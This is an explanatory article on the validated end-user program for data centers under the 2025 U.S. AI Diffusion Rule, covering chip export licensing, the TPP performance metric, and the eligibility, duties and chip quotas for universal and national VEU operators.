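# Data-center validated end-user status in the 2025 U.S. AI Diffusion Framework

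## U.S. export controls on AI chips before and under the January 2025 rule

On January 15, 2025, five days before the end of the Biden administration, the U.S. Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export the most advanced AI chips to any country. The rule offered companies that run data centers abroad an alternative to case-by-case licensing. A company that accepted duties on security, customers, use and reporting could become a validated end user (VEU) and receive chips, up to a quota, under one standing approval. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, according to a later update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a law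 firm's summary. On November 19, 2026, the administration formally repealed most of the text. The government therefore never enforced the VEU duties, but they remain a detailed plan for making data-center operators responsible for part of export control.

### How export licensing works

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licenses for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS also writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine when an exporter needs a license. The EAR cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so a chip is still subject to them after it leaves the United States.

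An exporter's obligations depend on five facts about the transaction, which BIS's *Part 732*, the guide for exporters within the regulations, lists: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does, such as supporting a weapons program. To identify the item, the exporter finds it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entry and the destination together usually show whether the sale needs a license, but the end user or end use can create a requirement where the destination alone does not. In 2024, for example, an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, needed a license for China but not for Canada, and it needed one for Singapore if the buyer had a Chinese parent company. Where a license is required, the exporter may still be able to use a license exception,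 a permission written into the regulations for everyone who meets its terms.

If no license exception fits, the exporter applies to BIS for a license. According to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report from Congress's audit office, BIS reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and must decide it or refer it to the President within 90 days. The regulations often set a presumption for or against approval. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant must provide enough evidence to overcome it.

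American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates these chips through foreign direct product rules, which extend the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to goods that foreign plants make with certain U.S. technology, software or equipment.

### Which chips, and how BIS measures them

The chips in question fall under ECCN 3A090.a, and computers that contain them fall under a companion entry, 4A090.a. BIS defines both by total processing performance (TPP). The technical notes to ECCN 3A090 give the formula:

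TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Data sheets count this as two operations, hence the factor of 2. Bit length is the size in bits of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

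An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824, usually rounded to 15,800. The result is the same with 8-bit numbers, because the speed doubles and the bit length halves. Morrison Foerster reports a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP is roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which implies the same figure per chip.

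A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. The H100's TPP is more than three times the first threshold. The second test covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine to do the work of large ones. Because TPP can be added up across chips, BIS also used it in the January 2025 rule to measure shipments, data centers and countries' total stocks. TPP measures only peak arithmetic performance, so two data centers with the same TPP can differ considerably in how well they train a model, depending on memory and the links between chips.

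### From China to the whole world

BIS first controlled advanced AI chips as a class in October 2022, when it required a license to send them to China. It argued that China could use them to modernize its military, design weapons and expand surveillance. The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A designer could avoid the controls by slowing that exchange without reducing processing power. Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below the thresholds, and BIS revised the rule in October 2023 to cover such chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The present thresholds of 4,800 and 1,600 date from that revision, which Rhodium Group's *All In US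 Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) judged more ambitious than the original.

The 2023 rules also extended the license requirement to more countries that BIS associated with national security or missile proliferation concerns, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A company now needed a license wherever it took delivery if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a country of concern, meaning Macau or any country under a U.S. arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5, which includes China). A Chinese cloud company, for example, needed a license to buy H100s for a data center in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company did not. In October 2024 BIS opened validated end-user status to data centers to ease shipments to the newly covered countries that were not countries of concern.

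Before the January 2025 rule, BIS had worried about even small numbers of advanced chips reaching particular recipients. In the text of the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it turned to large numbers of chips almost anywhere. BIS argued that training a leading AI model takes a large cluster of advanced chips, so a government that controls where such clusters go has some control over who can build such models. It also argued that chips can be diverted from any country, though the risk varies, so every export should need a license, with exceptions where the risk is low. BIS added that a worldwide requirement would show the government where the chips were, who held them and what they were for.

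BIS cited public reporting on Chinese companies that had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls as evidence of diversion. This reporting supports the case for a worldwide license requirement only indirectly, because sales to those subsidiaries had needed a license since October 2023, and any later purchases were failures to enforce that rule. A worldwide requirement could add a check by BIS on the buyer's identity before shipment, where previously the seller alone had judged whether a license was necessary.

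### Three groups of destinations and the routes to a chip

The rule divided the world into three groups, which the Congressional Research Service and many others call tiers. The first comprised the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland), five were in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand), and the other was Canada. BIS chose these allies for their measures against diversion and for an environment in which firms would use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Another group comprised the countries of concern, which remained under the existing strict controls. All other countries, including Poland, Israel, India and Brazil, formed the middle group.

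| Route | Who could use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for listed allies (License Exception AIA) | Companies with both their location and their headquarters in the United States or a listed ally | No cap on quantity |
| Small-order exception (License Exception LPP) | Recipients outside the countries of concern and without a parent there | 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s |
| Manufacturing exception (License Exception ACM) | Private companies that develop, make or store chips, with the same exclusions | No training of AI models |
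| Validated end-user status | Data-center operators that BIS had approved | Quotas and a list of continuing duties |
| Individual license, middle group | Other buyers | Presumption of approval until the country's quota ran out, then denial |
| Individual license, countries of concern | Buyers located or headquartered there | Presumption of denial |

The exception for allies depended on both where the company was headquartered and where the data center was located. A French company's data center in France qualified, but an Emirati company's data center in France and a French company's data center in Brazil did not. The buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the group without BIS's permission. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's orders reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

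The limit on small orders applied to a recipient's total purchases from all sellers, and the recipient had to certify that it was still below the limit. The seller had to ship directly, without a distributor, and notify BIS before shipping 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the operative text, which defines the recipient as the ultimate parent company that owns the chips, so a corporate group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through several subsidiaries. A separate exception continued to cover chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming computers.

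Validated status mattered most to an operator that wanted more than a small order in a middle-group country. Without it, the operator could seek individual licenses, each with a purchase order and generally valid for one year, and compete with every other buyer for what was left of the country's quota. With it, the operator had a larger quota of its own and did not need a license for each shipment. The VEU program was one of several routes, although the Congressional Research Service's summary describes the middle group as licensed through it. Under the rule, an unsuccessful VEU applicant remained eligible for ordinary licenses.

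### The control on model weights

The rule also controlled the export of AI models for the first time. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and someone who obtains them can run the model without repeating the training. BIS created a new entry, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. Applications to export these weights to companies from outside the United States and the listed allies faced a presumption of denial. Another foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights produced abroad with controlled chips.

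The rule left published model weights uncontrolled. It also exempted the weights of any closed model that took less computing to train than would be needed to match the best published model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. BIS reasoned that nobody has a motive to steal a closed model when a better one can be downloaded. It said it knew of no open model at the time that had been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

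The small-order exception allowed a buyer about 1,700 H100s per calendar year. Running nonstop at peak 16-bit speed, those chips would need almost two years to reach the same threshold of 10^26 operations, which is consistent with BIS's statement that the exception covered quantities well below those needed for the most advanced models. However, a buyer that used the full allowance for three years would have held about 5,100 H100s.

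The rule's control on model weights also set security conditions for data centers. Companies from the United States and the listed allies could store controlled weights abroad without a license, except in the countries of concern, if the facility met three of the security paragraphs in Supplement No. 10, the rule's list of duties for validated operators. The facility did not need validated status.

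### Why rented computing mattered

Instead of buying chips, a company can rent computing power from a data-center operator and run its own software on the operator's machines over the internet. This arrangement is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) dealt with the movement of goods, software and technology, and it was not obvious that renting out computing power moved any of them.

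In reply to an inquiry about cloud computing, BIS (2009) concluded in an advisory opinion of January 13, 2009, that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. However, a provider that sent the customer controlled software was exporting that software, and U.S. persons still needed a license for services they knew would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that a customer uses on a server without downloading it. DeButts (2014) counted this as BIS's third opinion on cloud services.

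These opinions predate the chip controls by years and were not written with AI training in mind, but they had a large effect after October 2022. A data center in Malaysia could lawfully buy H100s and rent them to a Chinese company that would have needed a license to buy the same chips. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), U.S. controls did not bar data centers from remotely serving customers in places where exporting the hardware would have required a license. The 2023 headquarters test did not prevent this because it applied to the buyers of the chips, not their users.

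The 2009 opinion still allowed BIS to restrict remote use through conditions on the sale of the hardware, without treating remote use as an export. The opinion dealt in part with computers shipped under a license exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them. BIS held that the bar continued to apply even when the owner used the computer to sell a service outside the EAR, though it excused cloud systems in which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. The AI Diffusion Rule also placed conditions on hardware sales. Buyers under the exception for allies had to certify that they would not rent the chips to companies from outside the group for training models covered by ECCN 4E091, and validated operators had to accept broader duties toward their customers. Even the remote-access rule of November 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues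 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes, regulates the hardware by requiring a license for chips bound for data centers that sell large amounts of computing to companies from countries of concern.

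## Validated end-user status from 2007 to October 2024

BIS created validated end-user status in 2007, long before it controlled AI chips, to speed up sales of civilian technology to China. For the next 17 years, most of the companies that held the status made chips or supplied chip factories. Their experience is the best available evidence of how the status works in practice, because no data center is publicly known to have received it.

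### Approving the buyer instead of the shipment

Under VEU status, BIS examines the buyer once instead of reviewing each transaction. It then publishes the buyer's name, approved sites and permitted items, and any seller may ship those items to those sites without a license. In return, the buyer certifies how it will use the items, keeps records and agrees to let U.S. officials inspect its premises.

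BIS introduced the status in *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), which also tightened controls on China. Exporters needed a license for about 20 types of product that had previously required none, if they knew that the buyer would put the products to military use. BIS argued that the status would reward companies that handled sensitive goods responsibly by giving them easier access to controlled technology than their competitors had. It estimated that exporters could save up to several million dollars a year on license applications.

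One industry commenter on the proposal suggested a "gold card" for trusted exporters, who could then sell a set range of products to any qualified customer in China. BIS refused, explaining that it wanted to decide for itself which customers were qualified. Other commenters objected that a public list of approved buyers would reveal exporters' customers to competitors. BIS replied that many Chinese buyers already had several American suppliers, all of whom would benefit from the buyer's approval. Many companies also feared that a failed application would put the buyer on an unofficial blacklist, so BIS wrote into the rule that a refusal created no new license requirement and did not disqualify the buyer from ordinary licenses.

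An interagency End-User Review Committee decides who receives the status. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy are members. The committee considers whether the applicant has worked exclusively on civilian projects, whether it has complied with U.S. export controls, whether it can meet the program's requirements, and what relationships it has with U.S. and foreign companies. It also considers the export controls of the country where the goods will be used, and that government's support for and adherence to multilateral export-control regimes. The 2007 rule gave the committee 30 days to decide on a complete application, but that period paused whenever the committee asked for more information. Under *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must be unanimous to approve a company but needs only a majority to remove one.

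### The dispute over inspections in China

BIS published the first five approvals in October 2007. By January 2008, critics were alleging that two of the five companies had ties to the Chinese military, and a member of Congress had asked how this could have happened, according to Export Law Blog's *Two of Five BIS Validated End Users Linked to Chinese Military* (2008). According to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*, the same critics noted that another approved company shared an address with a Chinese state trading firm then under U.S. sanctions. These allegations concerned the initial vetting and did not show that anyone had misused goods shipped under the program.

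More seriously, the United States had no agreement with China on inspecting the approved sites. Before the program began, some companies had warned BIS that China's Ministry of Commerce would refuse to allow checks. BIS replied that it would encourage Chinese cooperation. The two governments had a 2004 understanding on visits to check licensed goods, but BIS stated in the 2007 rule that VEU reviews were "separate and distinct" from those visits.

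In September 2008, GAO's *Export Controls* recommended that Commerce suspend the program in China until it had an agreement and procedures for on-site reviews. Commerce had been trying to conduct the reviews under the 2004 understanding, according to FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program*. That understanding required a Chinese government statement for each buyer's shipments, paperwork that VEU status was supposed to remove. China also barred foreign governments from conducting export-control interviews and investigations on its territory without permission. eWeek's *GAO Seeks Suspension of High-Tech Export Program* reported that the program, unlike licensed sales, did not require a check after shipment, so records reviews and occasional visits were the main ways to discover misuse.

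BIS disputed press coverage of the problem. According to Burns (2008), a lawyer who wrote about export controls, BIS said it had been able to make site checks in China and was only trying to formalize the procedures, but conceded that it might suspend the program if it could not formalize them. By then BIS had reportedly stopped accepting applications and closed the office that coordinated the committee's work.

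The United States and China reached an agreement in January 2009. GAO then recorded its recommendations as implemented, and Commerce officials told GAO they had begun reviewing approved facilities. BIS approved another company in China that April and its first in India in July. The agreement is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much notice China required or what inspectors could see. The dispute showed that a company's consent to inspection means little if its government can keep inspectors out.

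### Who held the status, and how the chip factories lost it

The list of approved companies is supplement no. 7 to part 748 of the EAR. When BIS reprinted it in October 2024, it had eleven entries, ten in China and one in India. Nine of the ten companies in China worked in semiconductors. Samsung, SK hynix, Intel, CSMC and Shanghai Huahong Grace ran chip factories, three others made or serviced chipmaking equipment, and AMD designed chips. The tenth entry in China covered a Boeing plant that made composite materials. The Indian entry covered a General Electric research and engineering center.

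Some approvals were much broader than others. The Boeing plant could receive certain machine tools only if their accuracy was no better than 13 microns. Samsung could receive almost anything it needed to make NAND, the memory used for storage, and SK hynix had a similar approval for DRAM, the working memory of computers. The main item excluded from both approvals was extreme ultraviolet equipment, which prints the finest circuits. BIS had widened both approvals in October 2023 and had also exempted the two companies from some of its restrictions on supplying chip production in China.

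BIS then began to shrink the program. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) reports that BIS removed three companies in December 2024, in a package that also placed restrictions on 140 others. On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the status from the remaining foreign-owned chip factories in China. The formal notice, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), covered the Samsung and SK hynix plants and a former Intel plant in Dalian, effective December 31. SK hynix had acquired the Dalian plant earlier that year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC said its Nanjing plant would lose the status on the same day, although neither the notice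 nor the October 2024 list names TSMC.

BIS gave a commercial reason for the withdrawal. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), it called the program a "Biden-era loophole" that let a few foreign companies equip factories in China without licenses, while no American-owned factory could do so. The program dates from the George W. Bush administration, so the phrase fits the 2023 expansion better. The official list also cites notices about Samsung and SK hynix from 2013. In the announcement and the notice, BIS did not accuse any of the companies of diverting goods or breaking the terms of its approval.

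Ordinary export licenses replaced the status, and BIS gave the companies 120 days to apply for and obtain them. BIS said it intended to approve what the companies needed to run their existing factories, but not what they needed to add capacity or upgrade the technology. This restored a control over capacity that BIS had largely given up in 2023, when it specified what kind of memory each plant could make but not how much. BIS expected the change to produce 1,000 more license applications a year. It estimated the extra work at 495 hours a year, or about half an hour per application, counting the time to fill in the form but not the wait for a decision.

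The withdrawals show that BIS can withdraw VEU status within a few months, for policy reasons, from a company it has not accused of wrongdoing. This is a risk for data-center operators because the status is most valuable to companies that make long-term investments on the assumption that supplies will continue.

### The October 2024 rule for data centers

BIS opened the status to data centers on October 2, 2024, in a rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule renamed the existing program General VEU and called the new version Data Center VEU. BIS argued that some countries to which advanced AI chip exports required a license could still offer highly trusted places to use the chips.

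| | General VEU | Data Center VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible countries | China and India | Countries that needed a license for advanced AI chips, except those under a U.S. arms embargo |
| Eligible items | Items that BIS listed for each company | Any item that needed a license and was necessary for a data center, with exceptions such as military goods |
| Permitted use | Civilian only in China, civilian or military in India | No weapons-related or other end uses that the EAR prohibit |
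| Place of use | The company's own facility, or one it effectively controlled | The operator's own facility |
| Transfers within the country | Allowed to the approved company | Allowed only between the operator's own approved sites |
| Regular reports | Yearly, from reexporters | Twice a year, from reexporters and the operator |

A data-center operator had to provide much more information in its application than a chip factory did. It had to list its current and potential customers unless a legal prohibition or other exceptional circumstance prevented it. It had to describe its relationships with governments, military organizations, and companies on BIS's Entity List and Military End-User List, which name foreign parties that face extra license requirements. It also had to explain its network, identify its service providers and describe its export-control training.

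For each site, the operator had to describe physical security and the controls on digital access, including which employees could reach the machines. An information security plan had to cover cybersecurity, monitoring, personnel and incident handling. Cloud providers also had to explain how they configured their systems and controlled customers' access to them. The plan had to state how much computing power each use of the data center required.

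The questions about customers and computing power reflected the risk that a remote customer could misuse an AI chip without removing it from the data center. That risk hardly arises with factory equipment, since a chipmaking machine is useful to a military supplier mainly if it leaves the approved site or makes parts for that supplier. BIS therefore told the committee to consider whether an operator could guard against "misuse and diversion of computing resources."

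The End-User Review Committee handled these applications under its existing procedures. If it approved one, BIS would send the operator a letter listing the permitted items and case-specific conditions. BIS's examples of conditions included barring access by people who worked for entities or countries of concern, admitting U.S. inspectors, and capping the computing power supplied to such entities or countries. The rule did not limit how many chips an approved data center could receive.

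Approved operators had to report to BIS every January and July. Each report was to include, "as appropriate," an inventory of the items received under the program, when they arrived and who received them, a description of how the operator was using its computing power, and a list of customers describing what each one used. Operators also had to let BIS review their records, including on site. Under General VEU, only companies that reexported goods to an approved buyer had to file regular reports.

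### What the October rule left unclear

Several requirements in the rule's preamble, where BIS explains its intentions, differ from those in the regulation itself. The preamble called for a cybersecurity plan that complied with relevant standards from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), while the regulation required only a cybersecurity plan. The regulation was stricter about suppliers. It required a plan to exclude all Chinese-made equipment and all Chinese vendors, whereas the preamble called for excluding only "prohibited" technology and vendors. Read literally, the regulation would cover even ordinary items such as cables and cooling units.

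The role of foreign governments was also unclear. According to the preamble, a company's national government would need to assure the Commerce and State Departments that the technology would be used safely and securely. BIS's announcement, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), said only that the program "may include" such assurances, and the regulation did not mention them. The preamble did not say whether a government had to promise access for U.S. inspectors, an issue that had nearly caused the program in China to fail. It also referred to both the "host country" and the company's "national government," which are different when, for example, a French company runs a data center in Saudi Arabia.

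BIS did not specify the thresholds for computing power. An operator could not tell from the rule how much computing power it could rent to a Chinese company, or whether BIS would measure the total capacity of the chips, the hours of use or the size of a single training run. The reporting requirement also set no minimum size for the customers that an operator had to list, although a large cloud company may have many thousands. The requirement to use the items at the operator's "own facility" also made things difficult for companies that rent space in other companies' buildings. General VEU expressly allowed a facility under the company's effective control, but the data-center provisions omitted those words.

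Some of this vagueness was probably deliberate, since BIS planned to set conditions case by case and expected only ten applications. It also said more regulations and guidance would follow, but invited operators to apply in the meantime. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split the status into universal and national versions, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* summarizes, and set out detailed duties in Supplement No. 10.

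### Whether any data center received the status

BIS said it would identify each approved data center by name and location in the EAR, so an approval should appear in supplement no. 7. All eleven entries in the October 2024 list are marked "General," but BIS published that list on the day the data-center program took effect, so it cannot show whether any data center was approved afterward. The later changes, in December 2024 and September 2025, removed chip companies, and no announcement of an approved data center is publicly known.

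The program remained in the regulations after the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* still included the VEU provisions and Supplement No. 10 in July 2026.

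## Which operators could be approved and how many chips they could install

The AI Diffusion Rule replaced the single data-center status created in October 2024 with two. Universal validated end-user (UVEU) status gave a company from the United States or a listed ally one approval for data centers in most of the world. National validated end-user (NVEU) status was open to companies from most of the world but covered each one in only one country. A UVEU's chip quota was a share of its own computing power, while an NVEU's was a set amount that rose each quarter until early 2027.

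### Who was eligible

| | Universal VEU | National VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the company or its ultimate parent | United States or a listed ally | Anywhere except the countries of concern |
| Location of data centers | Anywhere except the countries of concern | The country named in the approval |
| Conditions beyond Supplement No. 10 | None on the original application | Possible, depending on the location |
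| Customer list in the application | No | Yes |
| Arrangement between governments | Not a condition of approval | A condition under Supplement No. 10 |
| Quota | Percentages of the company's total computing power | Ceiling per company and per country |

A company could qualify for UVEU status through either its own headquarters or its parent's. The Brazilian subsidiary of a French company, for example, could apply because its parent was French. This test was looser than the one in the license exception for allies, which required both the company and its parent to be headquartered in allied countries. Read literally, the UVEU provision would also have let a British company with a Saudi parent apply, although the review committee could have rejected the application.

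The NVEU provision was looser still, because BIS opened the status to companies merely "located in" an eligible country. On its own, that wording would include the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. A separate paragraph of Supplement No. 10 excluded such subsidiaries by requiring applicants to be free of ownership, control or influence from countries of concern.

### Why the owner of the chips had to apply

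One company may own a data center's building, another may guard it, a third may own the servers and a fourth may manage them. The October 2024 rule did not say which of them should apply. In January 2025 BIS clarified that the applicant was the company that owned the chips.

If the owner could not certify every duty in Supplement No. 10 itself, it had to tell BIS which other companies were involved. It also had to submit signed certifications from those companies for UVEU status, or written assurances from them for NVEU status. A landlord that provided guards and fences could therefore vouch for physical security without holding VEU status.

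A company that operated chips it did not own needed its own approval, of the same type as the owner's. This ruled out some partnerships under UVEU status. For example, if a U.S. company owned chips in Abu Dhabi and an Emirati company operated them, the Emirati company would have needed UVEU status, but it was ineligible because its headquarters were in the UAE. The two companies would have had to try for NVEU status instead. BIS told companies that would jointly own and operate an NVEU to apply together.

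The rule did not define "operator," so it was unclear whether a contractor that only maintained servers, or one that managed them from another country, needed approval. BIS also kept the October wording that an approved company must use the chips at its "own facility," although the new provisions on landlords and other partners suggest that rented space was acceptable.

### The application file

An applicant submitted its request in the form used for advisory opinions and listed the items it wanted, with the export control number of each. A chip supplier could also apply on a customer's behalf. The government could also nominate a company, which could decline, according to the committee procedures of the Bureau of Industry and Security.

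The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* required all VEU applicants, including chip factories, to describe their ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, give the address of each site, and explain how they would keep records. Someone with authority to bind the company also had to sign a letter promising to follow the program's rules and to allow U.S. officials to conduct on-site reviews.

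Data-center applicants also had to answer the questions about security, networks and computing needs that BIS had introduced in October 2024. The January rule changed this part of the file in four ways:

- Only NVEU applicants had to list current and potential customers. A large U.S. cloud company could apply for UVEU status without giving BIS a list of thousands of names.
- The question about ties to governments and militaries now covered only those of countries of concern. The change had little effect, because the general part of the file still asked about ties to any government or military.
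- The supply-chain plan no longer had to exclude all Chinese-made equipment. It now covered the types of equipment named in Supplement No. 10, such as advanced chips and networking gear, which removed the problem of ordinary cables and cooling units.
- NVEU applicants had to describe how they could verify that chips had not left the approved country.

BIS's example of such verification was measuring "ping times to nearby secure servers." A ping time is how long a signal takes to reach a machine and return. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a machine that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. In a small country, that result could not rule out a move across the border. Applicants also only had to describe their ability to check. Supplement No. 10 did not require approved operators to run such tests or track individual chips.

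### Review and listing

The End-User Review Committee handled both UVEU and NVEU applications. BIS said that it would, "as appropriate," decide complete UVEU applications within 30 days of receiving them. It made no such commitment for NVEU applications, which were subject only to the committee's general deadline of 30 days after all the agencies had the complete application. An agency that disagreed with the outcome could appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a more senior interagency body.

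UVEU applicants also knew the conditions in advance, because BIS could not add any to the original approval beyond those in Supplement No. 10. For an NVEU, BIS could add requirements based on the location and its risks. Both kinds of applicant had until January 15, 2026 to meet the requirements in three of the supplement's security paragraphs, so a company could receive chips before its data center met the full standard.

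An approved company could choose to have the public list show its corporate address instead of the data center's location. If it did, or if the list had not yet been updated, the company could give sellers its approval letter as proof. By January 29, 2025, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), the Automated Export System, where exporters declare their exports, had a code for shipments to each kind of VEU.

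### Notice of new sites and of moving chips

A UVEU did not need another approval for each new data center, but it had to give BIS the address 180 days before the first chips arrived. BIS said it needed the notice to update the public list. A company that wanted to receive its first chips at a new site in Brazil on July 1 would have had to notify BIS by January 2.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* also required a UVEU to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, or before building or installing a data center in a country not covered by an earlier notice. The 60-day period mattered mainly for moves between existing sites, because sending chips to a new site required 180 days' notice, whether they came from the factory or from another of the company's data centers.

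BIS had promised not to add conditions to a company's original application for universal approval. But each time the company expanded into a new country, BIS could, after a 60-day notice, require licenses for the move or set more conditions for entering that country.

An NVEU needed a separate approval for each country. The rule set no notice period for adding a second site in a country where the company already had approval, although the company's approval letter would list physical addresses.

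### Arrangements between governments

To be eligible for NVEU status under Supplement No. 10, a company from the middle group also needed its government to have made an arrangement with the United States. It could lose that status if either government ended the arrangement. An operator with excellent security could therefore fail to qualify because of a diplomatic dispute it had no part in.

The main VEU provision made assurances optional, stating that they "may be sought" before approval, and referred to the government of the country where the company wished to operate. Supplement No. 10 made an arrangement compulsory and referred to the company's own government. For an Emirati company planning a data center in Kenya, the relevant government was Kenya's under the main provision and the United Arab Emirates' under Supplement No. 10. Since an NVEU applicant had to comply with Supplement No.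 10, the applicant would have been prudent to assume that an arrangement was compulsory.

The rule did not specify what an arrangement had to contain. It did not mention access for U.S. inspectors in this context, although that would have been an obvious subject after the earlier dispute with China.

UVEUs did not need an arrangement to enter a country, but if a country's arrangement ended, BIS could withdraw a UVEU's permission to operate there.

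### Quotas for companies from the United States and the listed allies

A UVEU's quotas were percentages of its total computing power. To calculate the total, the company added up the total processing performance (TPP) of all the advanced chips that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. Chips it rented from others did not count. Three limits applied:

- It could place at most 25 percent of the total outside the United States and the listed allies.
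- It could place at most 7 percent in any one country outside that group.
- If its headquarters were in the United States, it could place at most 50 percent abroad, including in the listed allies.

A U.S. cloud company with one million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. Of the 500,000 it could place abroad, at most 250,000 could be in countries outside the listed allies, and at most 70,000 in any one of those countries, such as Brazil. To use the full 250,000, it would have needed at least four such countries. A German company with the same number of chips would have had the same 250,000 and 70,000 limits but no obligation to keep chips in Germany.

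Because the limits were percentages, a company could expand in the middle group only by expanding elsewhere too. To install 80,000 chips in Brazil, the U.S. company would have needed a total of about 1.14 million, because 80,000 is 7 percent of that number. It would have had to buy about 143,000 more chips and install about 133,000 of them outside Brazil. In general, each chip in one middle-group country required about 13 elsewhere.

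A company could also exceed a limit by retiring old chips. If the U.S. company scrapped 200,000 chips at home, its 7 percent limit would fall to 56,000, below the 70,000 chips it had in Brazil. The rule specified that BIS would check the 50 percent limit on the company's twice-yearly reporting dates. It did not give a measurement date for the other two limits or explain what a company should do if it exceeded them without moving any chips.

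The 50 percent limit also gave some U.S. companies a reason not to apply. Under the exception for allies, a U.S. company without VEU status could install any number of chips in Japan or Germany. Once it became a UVEU, those chips counted toward the 50 percent it could keep abroad. A company with most of its chips in allied countries would have had to add capacity in the United States or move it there to get easier access to the middle group.

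### Ceilings for national VEUs

An NVEU's ceiling did not depend on how many chips the company owned elsewhere. BIS set it in TPP for each quarter. Dividing by the H100's TPP of about 15,824 gives the equivalent number of H100s:

| Quarter | Ceiling in TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
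| 2025, fourth | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The results are so close to round numbers that BIS probably began with a count of H100s. The ceiling rose by 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026 and then by 50,000 a quarter. A newer chip with twice the H100's TPP would have used twice as much of the quota.

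These figures were cumulative. An operator that had installed 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 could add 20,000 in the next quarter, not 120,000. An operator that received approval in the third quarter of 2026 and had no chips could install 220,000 at once. Chips that an operator lost, scrapped or sold no longer counted, so it could replace them.

The ceiling applied separately to each company in each country. An operator approved in three countries had a full quota in each, and any number of NVEUs could operate in one country without sharing a quota. Five NVEUs could together have installed 1.6 million H100s in one country by 2027. The ceilings therefore limited how much computing power one company could install in a country, but not the country's total.

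For most companies, the NVEU ceiling in a single country was higher than the UVEU ceiling. In early 2025, a UVEU needed about 570,000 H100s worldwide before 7 percent of its total matched the NVEU ceiling of 40,000. In 2027, it would have needed about 4.6 million. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated total AI chip deliveries at roughly 15 million H100 equivalents.

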